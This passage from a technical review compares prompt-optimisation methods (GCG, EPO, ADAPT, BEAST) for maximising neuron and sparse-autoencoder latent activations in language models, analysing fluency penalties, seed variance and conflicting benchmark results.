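The first step up, changing "a" to "your", raises perplexity only from 72 to 91 and makes "dog" the most likely next token. The last step raises perplexity more than thirtyfold for a gain of only 1.33. The lowest weight selects the fourth prompt, the middle weight the third and the highest weight the second. If EPO chose from all seven published prompts, its eight weights would select only five of them, so some places would hold duplicates.

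The activation lost by requiring fluent prompts also varies between internal features. For a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reached an activation of 2.59, compared with 6.71 for the best prompt overall. For a neuron in layer 17, the drop was much smaller, from 3.62 to 3.03. Each neuron had only one run, so the ratios might differ in another run. For random directions, accepting an alignment three standard deviations below the best was enough to find prompts with cross-entropies very similar to those of ordinary text.

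Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy. SAE latents can be on a much larger scale. Suppose one candidate has an activation of 200 and a cross-entropy of 10, while another has 150 and 5. The two tie when

$$200 - 10\lambda = 150 - 5\lambda,$$

which gives $\lambda = 10$. Every smaller weight prefers the less fluent candidate. On a latent whose activations are twenty times smaller, the two would tie at 0.5, and five of the eight weights would prefer the fluent one. Dividing the activation by the dataset maximum before applying the penalty would make a given weight mean the same thing for every latent.

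### How a population fills with near-copies

A child in EPO shares 11 of its 12 tokens with its parent, and every child competes for every place. If one family of prompts is ahead on both activation and fluency, it wins under all eight weights. Suppose the best child of one prompt has an activation of 20 and a cross-entropy of 6, while the best child of another has 15 and 6.5. The second family is eliminated immediately, even if it was two swaps away from an activation of 50. A larger activation scale makes this more likely, because the eight weights then rank the candidates in nearly the same order.

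Restarts contribute to the problem because every prompt in the new population descends from a single surviving prompt. They can still help the search escape, since the survivor is chosen using a randomly drawn weight and may not be the prompt with the highest activation.

Prompts on the published frontiers resemble each other. For the layer 17 neuron, one run produced 12 prompts. Nine are variations on something being a "hit" or "format" on TV, and the other three begin with "UCLA", so the run gives about two distinct examples of what activates the neuron.

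Cardoso and colleagues attribute EPO's weak results on SAE latents to this convergence. In their view, EPO fills its six places with fluent variations of one prompt, so it resembles a single GCG run, whereas their GCG baseline takes the best of six independent searches. They don't report how similar EPO's surviving prompts were, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Results from Graham and colleagues fit the explanation. They gave GCG a population of one and EPO a population of eight. Over all outputs, fluent or not, EPO's prompts averaged 3.33 times the dataset maximum and GCG's averaged 2.18 times. EPO's population seems to improve on one greedy search but work much less well than several independent ones. But the larger population also lets EPO score more candidates per iteration, which could account for some or all of its lead over a single run.

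### ADAPT: protected groups

ADAPT limits competition by dividing its prompts into three groups, each of which comes from its own beam search. With Cardoso and colleagues' settings, the main loop goes like this:

1. Choose gradient-guided swaps or logit swaps for the whole iteration, with equal probability.
2. Make 32 candidates from each prompt.
3. Score each candidate on activation, minus any fluency penalty.
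4. Fill two guaranteed places in each group with that group's best prompts.
5. Fill the free places from all groups together. There are four if the next iteration uses gradients and 14 if it uses logit swaps, which need less compute per prompt.
6. After 25 iterations, return the prompt with the highest activation, ignoring fluency.

The guaranteed places retain each group's best prompt from all iterations so far, whereas GCG can replace its best prompt with a worse one. They also keep a group in the search while other groups score higher. In the earlier example, the family at 15 would survive alongside the one at 20 if the two were in different groups.

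Free places let the search put more effort into promising groups, but no group can take more than twice an equal share of them. With 14 free places and three groups, an equal share is about 4.7, so one group can take at most nine. Including its two guaranteed places, that group can hold at most 11 of the 20 prompts.

Cardoso and colleagues give two different rules for filling free places. In their text, the places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, but in their pseudocode they go to the candidates with the highest scores. If one group improves from 40 to 42 and another from 15 to 22, the group at 22 ranks first under the rule in the text, and the group at 42 ranks first under the pseudocode. Ranking by improvement protects diversity better, but it also gives places to groups that are improving only because they started badly.

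The fluency penalty grows during the run. Its weight at iteration $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + \exp(-s\,(t - t_{\text{mid}}))},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest weight, $s$ sets how suddenly the penalty increases, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the iteration at which it reaches half its maximum. A candidate $c$ with activation $f(c)$ then scores

$$f(c) - \lambda_t \max(0, \mathrm{CE}(c) - \tau),$$

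so a prompt with a cross-entropy below the threshold $\tau$ pays nothing. Cardoso and colleagues set the maximum weight to 3. With a threshold of 6, for example, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 8 would lose at most six units of activation. The early search can therefore pass through gibberish that a constant penalty would have ruled out.

ADAPT did better than GCG on most latents, but we can't tell how much its selection rule contributed. Its starting prompts and mix of edits also differ from GCG's, and Cardoso and colleagues report no version of ADAPT without groups. Running ADAPT with candidates from every group competing for all its places would measure the rule's contribution.

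### Testing the fluency penalty

A fluency penalty could lead to higher activations by steering the search away from local optima among gibberish prompts. It could also make the final prompts easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both ideas.

To test how a penalty affects the search, they added one to GCG, with a fixed weight of 0.3, 1, 3 or 9 in each run. They used 50 latents from the last three of the six layers they studied. More than half were among the two-fifths of latents on which plain GCG had performed worst, so the penalty had plenty of room to help. Instead, higher weights lowered the activation across the whole set.

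This is good evidence that a constant penalty doesn't help greedy search on these latents. It is weaker evidence about ADAPT, whose penalty is small at first, and about EPO, which keeps prompts for several penalty weights and restarts from one of those prompts.

In an earlier experiment, the fluency penalty also made a demanding target harder to reach. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied a modified EPO to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and the first Gemma 2B model. They tried to activate two latents at once, one for Wonder Woman and one for legalisation, and succeeded only with a very low fluency weight. Text that strongly activates both on one token is presumably rare in ordinary English.

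### Human ratings of the prompts

To test interpretability, Cardoso and colleagues had their three human raters score prompts for 60 latents, the same 50 plus ten with activation ratios above 1. For each latent, the raters saw a description written by the authors, the top dataset examples and three prompts in random order, one each from plain GCG, GCG with a fluency weight of 1, and ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1, for no visible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the examples. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

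Adding the penalty to GCG did not clearly change the average rating but slightly narrowed the spread. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than the others.

For plain GCG, activation and rating have a correlation of 0.645, but this is measured across different latents, so it doesn't show that increasing a particular latent's activation improves clarity. A latent that responds to one common word may be easy to activate and easy to recognise, while a subtle one may be hard to activate and hard to recognise, which would be enough to make the two scores rise together. Adding ten latents with high ratios also widened the range, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

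ADAPT's result avoids this problem because the raters compared prompts for the same latents. It suggests that a better search produces clearer prompts. However, ADAPT also has a fluency penalty and takes many of its tokens from the model's own predictions, so higher activation may not be the only reason its prompts were clearer.

The lack of improvement from the penalty is also less conclusive than it looks. Most of the latents came from later layers, where activations tend to be larger, so a weight of 1 may have been too small to change the prompts much. Heavier penalties would have tested readability better, even if they lowered activation somewhat, but the raters didn't see prompts from the runs that used them.

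The raters also saw a description of the pattern. A grade of 3 meant that they could understand the pattern with the description but not from the prompt alone. The study therefore measures how well people recognise a pattern they already know about, but interpretability researchers usually have to discover it themselves. Fluency might matter more for discovery, because a reader without a description has to guess which of ten strange tokens are important.

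### The case for fluent prompts

Thompson and colleagues argue for fluency because people have to interpret the results, and a search with no constraint on the text produces gibberish. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, more revealing of the model's mechanisms and more likely to represent general patterns.

The first two reasons are strong for finding inputs that could cause harm, since a safety tester has good reason to prefer text that a user might write. They are weaker for learning what a latent represents. Jailbreak researchers also value fluency because it gets prompts past filters that block improbable text, but Cardoso and colleagues point out that no such filter applies when a prompt is used to activate a latent.

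There is little evidence that fluent prompts are more useful for interpretation. Cardoso and colleagues' ratings don't support this claim, although they are a weak test because the fluency penalty was light. Shabalin and colleagues found that for latents that respond only to the last few tokens, a larger penalty made the text before those tokens more fluent but didn't help to interpret the latents.

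Cross-entropy is also an imperfect measure of readability. Besides favouring repetition, it favours generic sentences and depends on the language model used to calculate it, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. Among sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" unusually had the highest. Unexpected words raise perplexity most in short texts, which have little context to make them predictable, and prompts for SAE latents are often only ten tokens long.

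Shabalin and colleagues also found that Gemma gave high probabilities to fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the start of a text, so the fluency penalty kept favouring prompts that began with them. They fixed this by placing the usual opening of a chat before the prompt. In *FLRT* (2024), Thompson and Sklar made the fluency penalty less dependent on one model by averaging cross-entropy over several, and added a separate penalty for repeated tokens.

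Even a large population doesn't guarantee readable prompts. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, ran EPO with a population of 100 prompts for 1,000 iterations, targeting directions associated with traits such as sycophancy in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent.

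Saini and colleagues also replaced the gradient-guided swaps with random ones. The resulting prompts suppressed the unwanted trait less in all nine combinations of trait and model, so a large population didn't make up for poorer proposals. But the researchers measured the models' answers, and the effect on the activations may have been different.

### What gibberish does inside a model

The disagreement over fluency partly depends on whether a model processes gibberish the same way as ordinary text. If it does, a gibberish prompt that strongly activates a latent should contain what the latent normally responds to. Otherwise, the prompt may activate the latent for reasons that rarely apply to real text.

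In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed 208 gibberish prompts, each ten tokens long, that a variant of GCG had found to make Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. Digits, punctuation and code fragments made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the tokens they had to keep.

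The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. The other remaining tokens were keywords or fillers. Keywords had few workable substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Fillers could not be removed, but hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace them. When the four authors marked the tokens that seemed important, those tokens had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. This suggests that gibberish prompts are easier to interpret when the reader knows what they do.

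The same approach should work on activations. After a search, a researcher could delete tokens one by one and keep only those whose removal lowers the activation. This would make the prompt clearer without adding a fluency penalty to the search. Thompson and colleagues did something similar by trying 32 replacements at each position and recording how far a neuron's activation fell. In their examples, a layer 2 neuron depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

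Other studies found larger differences between gibberish and ordinary text. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) found fairly deep differences at every stage of processing and suggested that models have a distinct pathway for unnatural text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) searched for gibberish that made models respond as they would to a given natural prompt. Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy using a few values inside the model.

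However, setting those values to zero disrupted the model's predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt. This is hard to explain if there is a separate pathway that only gibberish depends on. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that models filter out the noise and infer a meaning from the remaining words.

All these studies optimised a model's output, which the search could reach through any internal computation. An activation target constrains one point in that computation. Cardoso and colleagues argue that this makes a fluency constraint less necessary, since a prompt can't score well without activating the latent. But the layers before the latent are still unconstrained, and latents can overlap, so an unusual combination of tokens could activate the target latent for an unintended reason.

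Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted GCG to change or add a single token, with goals that included switching a chosen SAE latent on or off. In most of their scenarios, these edits could manipulate the SAE's readings without notably affecting the underlying model's activations. A latent can evidently be on when the text has little to do with its usual meaning.

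This is consistent with the finding that prompts with activation ratios above 1 are mostly interpretable. Li, Srinivas and colleagues counted a latent as switched on if its activation was above zero, a much lower bar than exceeding the dataset maximum. Weak activations are more suspect than strong ones. For a strong but unreadable prompt, a researcher could put its keywords into an ordinary sentence and measure the activation again. If it stays high, the keywords probably explain the latent's response. If it drops sharply, the response depended on something specific to the unreadable prompt.

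## Sensitivity to the starting prompt and the random seed

Two runs of the same optimiser on the same feature can end with very different activations because they make different random choices and may start from different prompts. In GCG, the random choices are the position and token of each candidate swap. EPO also draws a random fluency weight at each of its periodic restarts. The random seed, a number that initialises the program's random number generator, determines all of these choices.

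For a given feature, let $A$ be the final activation and $s$ the starting prompt. The variance of $A$ over many runs splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid s]\big) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid s)\big].$$

Variation between starting prompts is how much their average results differ, and variation between seeds is how much runs from the same prompt differ. Suppose three runs from one prompt end at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of the dataset maximum, and three from another end at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The averages differ by 0.3, but a researcher who ran each prompt once might have got 0.7 and 0.6 and concluded that the starting prompt hardly matters. Looking for better starting prompts is worthwhile if most of the variation is between prompts, while extra runs help even from the same prompt if most of it is between seeds.

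The second part is likely to be large for GCG. With the settings that Cardoso and colleagues used, each step draws 32 candidates from a pool of 5,120 swaps. Two runs from the same prompt have the same pool at the first step, but there is an 82% chance that they share no candidates, so they usually diverge immediately.

### Sixty runs on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, with a different seed and different random starting tokens each time. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

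The run that ended at 2.4 stayed well below the activation of about 5 at which this neuron starts to behave consistently, so it provided no evidence about what the neuron represents. Anyone who had done only that run might have given up on the neuron.

The range across 60 runs is larger than the typical difference between two runs. If the results were roughly normally distributed, 60 runs would span about 4.6 standard deviations. A range of 7.8 would then imply a standard deviation of about 1.7, and two runs picked at random would differ by about 1.9 on average. That is still a large difference for a neuron whose highest known activation is about 10.

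EPO's restarts didn't prevent this spread. The starting tokens and the seed changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the spread. It also tested only one neuron, which may not be typical.

The variation is also useful. Thompson and colleagues pooled the 60 runs to compile their list of phrases that excite the neuron, which includes "so if", the Spanish "ejemplo" and several misspellings. They describe different seeds ending in different local optima as a mild natural source of diversity. A researcher who wants to know everything a feature responds to may learn more from ten different prompts that each reach an activation of 8 than from a single prompt that reaches 10.

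### Repeating GCG from the same prompt

Cardoso and colleagues separated the effect of the starting prompt from that of the random seed. In their main benchmark, GCG started from the same six prompts for every latent. They chose the prompt with the highest average final activation, written by a language model, and the one with the lowest, made of random tokens. They then ran GCG three times from each on the 50 harder latents that they also used to test the fluency penalty.

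Runs from the same prompt differed considerably. For each latent and prompt, Cardoso and colleagues took the gap between the best and worst of the three runs and divided it by the dataset maximum. The median gap was 0.20. If the results for each latent were roughly normally distributed, that would imply a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the best of six runs would typically beat an average run by about 0.16.

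A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that GCG is reliable on a latent, because all three runs may have failed. Suppose a run either finds the latent's pattern or misses it, and finds it with probability $p$. The chance that three runs disagree is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3,$$

which is 75% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 14% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. The gap should be largest for latents of middling difficulty.

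The model-written prompt led to higher activations in 62% of configurations. Cardoso and colleagues call this a consistent advantage, which seems too strong. If each latent counts once, 62% is 31 out of 50, and 50 fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The win rate also doesn't show how large the advantage was.

The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. Cardoso and colleagues compared only two, the ones that had done best and worst before. Two typical prompts would probably differ less. The 50 latents also came from the 486 in the main benchmark, so the test partly reused the data behind that choice. With only one prompt of each kind, we can't tell whether GCG benefits from model-written text in general or from something about that particular text. Running GCG from 20 new prompts of each kind, several times each, would answer this.

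Still, the experiment is good evidence that the seed matters for these latents. The evidence that the starting prompt matters is weaker.

### Best of six is not comparable with one run

When runs vary this much, the same algorithm can look poor or dependable depending on the number of runs per feature. If one run succeeds with probability 0.3, at least one of six independent runs succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$.

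A success rate near 0.3 is plausible for a needle-in-a-haystack latent. Suppose the latent needs one particular token in the last position, and that token stays on GCG's shortlist throughout. Each candidate has a 1 in 5,120 chance of being the right swap. A run of 50 steps scores 1,600 candidates, so it tries the right swap at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5120}\right)^{1600} \approx 0.27.$$

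Six such runs would find it 85% of the time. The failures here come from too few draws, not from a local optimum, so a longer run would help as much as more runs.

The studies of internal features differ widely in how many runs they used. The last column applies the same hypothetical success rate of 0.3 to each.

| Test | Starting prompts | Runs per feature | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
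| Thompson and colleagues, six neurons | Random tokens | 1 | 30% |
| Graham and colleagues, SAE latents | Random strings from a web corpus | 3 | 66% |
| Cardoso and colleagues, GCG on SAE latents | Six fixed prompts | 6 | 88% |
| Thompson and colleagues, "example" neuron | Random tokens | 60 | Over 99.9% |

An average success rate alone isn't enough to correct for this afterwards. The 88% figure assumes that every latent has the same 0.3 chance of success per run. If half the latents had a 0.6 chance and the other half had none, the average for a single run would still be 0.3, but six runs would succeed on only about 50% of the latents. A fair comparison needs the result of every run, or at least the same number of runs and the same total compute for each optimiser. The starting prompts should match too. Ben-Tov and Sharif matched compute when they compared optimisers on jailbreaks.

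### Words made of two tokens

More runs help partly because each one can get stuck in a different place. Thompson and colleagues describe two-token words as a common trap. Suppose a feature responds to "sunrise", which the tokeniser splits into "sun" and "rise", and the current prompt contains "breakfast", split into "break" and "fast". The numbers below are invented.

| Word in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Activation minus cross-entropy |
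|---|---|---|---|
| breakfast | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| sunfast | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| breakrise | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| sunrise | 9 | 5 | 4 |

With a fluency weight of 1, both single swaps lower the score, so "breakfast" is a local optimum even though "sunrise" is far better. Without the penalty, "sunfast" is an improvement and the search can continue to "sunrise". "Breakfast" would still be a local optimum without the penalty only if neither half of "sunrise" raised the activation by itself.

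GCG and EPO move to the best new candidate even when it is worse than the current prompt, so they don't stop at a local optimum. But the least harmful swap usually replaces an unimportant token elsewhere in the prompt. The search then keeps changing those other tokens and never breaks up "breakfast".

A fluent starting prompt may make this trap worse when there is a fluency penalty, because nearly every first step towards a new word makes a well-formed sentence less fluent. Inserting "sun" into a prompt of random tokens adds little to the penalty, since the surrounding text is already improbable.

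### Targets with no partial reward

With some targets, a partly correct answer scores no better than a wrong one. The password models from Graham and colleagues are an extreme case. EPO recovered the one-token password 5.1% of the time and GCG 2.5% of the time, and neither ever recovered a longer password. The objective was an output logit, not an internal activation.

All these runs started from the same sentence, "Hello and welcome and also good luck!", so they differed only in their random choices. Each lasted 50 iterations because Graham and colleagues had found that longer runs did not help. The team scored 50 prompts per method, so the rates correspond to two or three recoveries for EPO and about one for GCG, which is too few to rank the two methods.

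EPO's rate is also close to that of blind guessing. If each run made 32 candidates from each of eight prompts, as in Thompson and colleagues' settings, it would score 12,800 swaps in 50 iterations. The same number of random draws from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would include "flower" about 5% of the time. The comparison is rough because several spellings of the word may have their own tokens and one run may have supplied more than one of the scored prompts. But it fits Graham and colleagues' explanation that the objective gives no signal until the whole password is present. It's unsurprising that no run found the longer passwords, since there are about 65 billion possible pairs of tokens.

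EPO also found prompts that get wrong answers without the password. Some put a new question before the original one, and others set a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. These prompts already score well, so the search gains little by moving away from them.

Both problems should be less severe for activation targets. A prompt can't raise a latent's activation just by changing the subject, unless the latent responds to the new subject. Most swaps also change the pre-activation at least slightly, though a slight change may be noise from overlapping latents. If a latent responds only to a complete phrase, that phrase could still be as hard to find as a password. Nobody has measured how common such latents are.

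### Starting from relevant text

A starting prompt can also contain information about the target. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BayesPrompt* on 371 trivia questions. They gave the optimiser an answer, such as "Roger Federer", and had it search for a prompt that makes a small Llama model likely to produce that answer. Some runs started from random tokens, and others from a "warm start", a question written by a second model that they had trained to generate questions from answers.

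GCG's prompts already made the answer more probable than the real question did, and the warm start hardly changed that probability. The warm start made the prompts more fluent, but still far less fluent than real questions. One warm-started prompt for "Roger Federer" was mostly gibberish with the word "tennis" in it.

When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added a fluency term to GCG's objective, the warm start made the prompts much more fluent but the answers less probable. The fluent start and the fluency penalty may together have kept the search near its starting point, but the team didn't test that explanation.

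These results may not carry over to activations. GCG reached high answer probabilities from random tokens, so a better starting prompt could add little. GCG often fell short on Cardoso and colleagues' harder latents, so a good starting prompt could help more there. However, their model-written starting prompt was the same for every latent, so it contained no information about any of them.

Saini and colleagues ran EPO on an internal direction, starting either from random tokens or from a short phrase related to the trait they wanted to suppress, such as "Please answer honestly" for sycophancy. They report that the phrases led to more fluent prompts without a significant loss of effect, but they do not give the activations reached from each kind of start.

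In Saini and colleagues' examples, much of a starting phrase can survive optimisation. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" became "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", even after 1,000 iterations on a prompt of only eight tokens. The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 71% to 52%, where 50% is ideal. For three other phrases, it fell from 69–72% to 54–59%. Prompts optimised from random tokens brought Llama to 50%, so starting from a phrase may have made the prompts less effective, but they don't say which model the phrase examples come from.

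For an SAE latent, the obvious relevant text to start from is the top dataset example. A search that starts there and never discards its best prompt can't end below an activation ratio of 1, provided the prompt keeps enough of the passage to reproduce its activation. But the search may only refine a pattern the researcher already knows, such as the recent celebrities in the top examples for Graham and colleagues' famous-people latent. This start is also unavailable for a new direction if nobody has scanned a corpus for text that activates it.

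### ADAPT's beam-search start

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to find its own starting prompts by beam search:

1. Take 5,000 single-token prompts and score them.
2. Run three separate beam searches, each with its own initial set and a beam of 30 prompts.
3. Extend each prompt in 32 ways, by appending a token that the model considers likely or inserting one in the middle.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts within each beam, and repeat.
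5. Pass the best prompts found at any length to the main search, labelled with the beam they came from.

The first step tests far more possibilities than a single random prompt can. Suppose a share $q$ of the vocabulary activates a latent as a single token. The chance that at least one of 5,000 random tokens does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{5000}.$$

If one token in 1,000 activates the latent, the chance that the randomly drawn tokens include an activating one is over 99%. For a single random ten-token prompt read only at its last position, the chance is about 0.1%. If only one token in 256,000 activates the latent, the chance for the full set of random tokens falls to 2%, so the search usually has to reach that token through the model's predictions, a gradient-guided swap or a rising pre-activation.

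Scoring the whole vocabulary would close that gap for latents that can fire on a single token. It would take 51 times as many one-token prompts, but one scan could cover every latent in the model, and ADAPT could then start each search with the best tokens for that latent.

Like parallel runs, the three beams protect against a poor early choice. If each found the right pattern with probability 0.3, at least one would do so 66% of the time. Unlike GCG's six runs, the beams also start the main search from prompts that have already outperformed thousands of others.

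ADAPT doesn't require the user to choose a starting prompt, but chance still affects its results because the beams depend on random draws. Cardoso and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between seeds. They also didn't run GCG from the prompts that the beam searches produced, a test that would show how much of ADAPT's advantage comes from its starting point.

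## Head-to-head results on activation targets

Two studies have run GCG and EPO on large sets of SAE latents, with opposite results. Graham and colleagues, who presented their ContextBench benchmark at ICLR 2026, found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents. In a preprint, Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. Both teams reported results on Gemma 2 2B and took their dataset maxima from Neuronpedia. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that they gave GCG different numbers of attempts at each latent.

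### The two designs

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with detailed results | 102 | 486 |
| Layers | 15 and above | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens (8–15 for EPO) |
| Iterations | 150 | 50 for GCG and EPO, 25 for ADAPT |
| GCG | Three runs of one prompt | Six prompts in parallel |
| EPO | Three runs with a population of eight | One population of six |
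| Activation read at | The highest token, or the mean | The last token |
| Prompts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |

ContextBench contains 205 latents, about half from Llama 3.1 8B, but the detailed results cover only the 102 from Gemma. Graham and colleagues picked the latents by hand to vary in density (how often a latent fires), vocabulary diversity (how many different tokens or concepts activate it) and locality. They left out latents that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

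Cardoso and colleagues replaced this judgement with formulas. Density is the share of tokens on which the latent fires. For a latent's top $N$ dataset examples, with activation $a_i^{(j)}$ at token $i$ of example $j$, the other two measures are

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different peak tokens}}{N}.$$

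A latent that fires on one token per example has a locality of 1, and one that fires equally on ten tokens has a locality of 0.1. If the peak token is "bank" in 12 of 15 examples and "river" in the other three, the diversity is 2/15, or 0.13.

The sample came from the first 1,000 latents in each of the six layers, divided into 27 cells (low, medium and high on each of three measures), with equal numbers drawn from each cell. The text gives four latents per cell, but the total of 81 per layer implies three.

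### Results on ContextBench

Each cell gives the percentage of latents on which the row method reached a higher maximum activation than the column method. Some pairs add up to less than 100% because of ties.

| Row beats column (%) | EPO-Inpainting | EPO-Assist | EPO | GCG | Dataset examples | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | – | 56.0 | 60.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| EPO-Assist | 42.0 | – | 57.0 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 98.7 |
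| EPO | 37.0 | 38.0 | – | 92.4 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GCG | 7.6 | 5.1 | 6.3 | – | 68.8 | 82.1 |
| Dataset examples | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 31.2 | – | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 17.3 | – |

The 95% confidence interval for EPO's win rate against GCG is 86.2% to 97.5%, so its lead is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the three EPO methods is much less certain. Against plain EPO, the interval is 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting and 47.4% to 66.3% for EPO-Assist, so EPO-Assist may be no better than plain EPO.

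The ranking also changed when Graham and colleagues targeted and scored mean activation. EPO-Inpainting's win rate against EPO fell to 53.5%, and EPO-Assist beat EPO-Inpainting on 64.4% of latents. GCG beat every other method, with win rates ranging from 59.8% against EPO-Inpainting, through 68.4% against EPO, to 81.0% against GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's 17.3% against dataset examples probably understates how well it did. Only 261 of the 612 texts it wrote fell within the accepted cross-entropy range. Those 261 averaged 0.45 times the dataset maximum, while all 612 averaged 0.68. If these are simple averages over texts, the 351 rejected ones averaged about 0.85, slightly more than the 0.80 for all the dataset examples. GPT-4o writes fluently, so the filter presumably rejected many of its texts for being too predictable. The minimum cross-entropy of 3 is meant to exclude repetition but can also exclude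 ordinary prose.

### Results on the ADAPT benchmark

Cardoso and colleagues compared the highest activation each method reached, however strange the prompt.

| Row beats column (%) | ADAPT | GCG | EPO | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 70.4 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| GCG | 29.6 | – | 63.2 | 56.4 |
| EPO | 21.4 | 36.8 | – | 49.8 |
| BEAST | 12.8 | 43.6 | 50.2 | – |

With 486 latents, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. GCG's lead over BEAST is therefore small but probably real, and EPO and BEAST perform about equally well. ADAPT's lead over all three is well beyond sampling error.

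The comparison may have favoured ADAPT. Cardoso and colleagues designed it around failures they had seen in the other methods on this kind of target, and ran those methods with default settings adapted from the original code. They don't say whether they tuned ADAPT on latents from the benchmark. An independent team could settle this by running ADAPT on new latents.

### Why EPO and GCG change places

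A simple calculation shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one makes $a$ independent attempts at a latent and the other makes $b$. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first method wins with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Six attempts would beat one 86% of the time.

On ContextBench, GCG and EPO each had three runs per latent. GCG made one attempt per run, for a total of three, while EPO carried eight prompts per run, for a total of 24. If each EPO prompt were equivalent to one GCG attempt, EPO would win 24/27 (89%) of the time without being a better algorithm. The confidence interval around its observed win rate of 92.4% includes 89%.

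The ADAPT benchmark compared six separate GCG prompts with one EPO population of six, and GCG won on 63.2% of the latents. If all twelve prompts had been independent and equally good, each method would be expected to win half. GCG's share would be 63.2% if EPO's six prompts were worth about 3.5 independent ones, since 6/(6 + 3.5) ≈ 0.632. This is plausible, because prompts in an EPO population tend to resemble each other and some trade activation for fluency.

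The number of attempts may also explain why GCG won on ContextBench under mean activation. The full results for maximum activation contain 306 GCG prompts, exactly three per latent. The full results for mean activation contain 2,391, about 23 per latent, which is close to eight prompts from each of three runs. EPO's total increased much less, from 838 prompts for the maximum to 1,196 for the mean.

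| Comparison | GCG prompts per latent | EPO prompts per latent | Latents on which GCG won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, maximum | 3 | Three populations of 8 | 6.3% |
| Graham and colleagues, mean | About 23 | Three populations of 8 | 68.4% |
| Cardoso and colleagues, last token | 6 | One population of 6 | 63.2% |

GCG lost to EPO by wide margins when it had far fewer prompts and won by similar margins when it had about as many. Graham and colleagues don't explain the extra GCG prompts, which could be intermediate results from the same three runs. The formula also doesn't account for latents on which every attempt fails, however many are made.

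The fluency window had only a small effect on average activations. Removing it raised EPO's average from 3.11 to 3.33 times the dataset maximum and GCG's from 2.11 to 2.18, so GCG's rejected prompts were only slightly stronger than those that passed. EPO's unfiltered average understates the best that EPO reached, because it includes EPO's most fluent prompts, which usually have lower activations. However, averages can hide differences between individual latents, and Graham and colleagues don't report win rates without the window.

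The window cut GCG's already small set of prompts from 306 to 124, and EPO's from 838 to 754. On the latents where GCG had any valid prompt, it had about 1.5 on average, while EPO had more than seven.

GCG had a valid prompt on 80 latents and EPO had one on 101. The published percentages fit a comparison on 79 latents, of which EPO won 73, GCG won five and one was a tie. That leaves 22 latents on which only EPO had a valid prompt. These can't account for the reversal, because even if GCG had won all 22, EPO would still have won 73 of 101, or 72%.

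Neither study varied prompt length. In principle, longer prompts could make a small search less effective, because the same number of candidates has to cover more positions. But Cardoso and colleagues let EPO's prompts grow to 15 tokens while keeping GCG's at ten, and EPO still did worse.

Short runs may have hurt EPO more. If it restarts every 30 iterations, as in its original version, it restarts only once in a run of 50 iterations but at least four times in a run of 150. The longer runs on ContextBench therefore gave it more chances to leave a local optimum.

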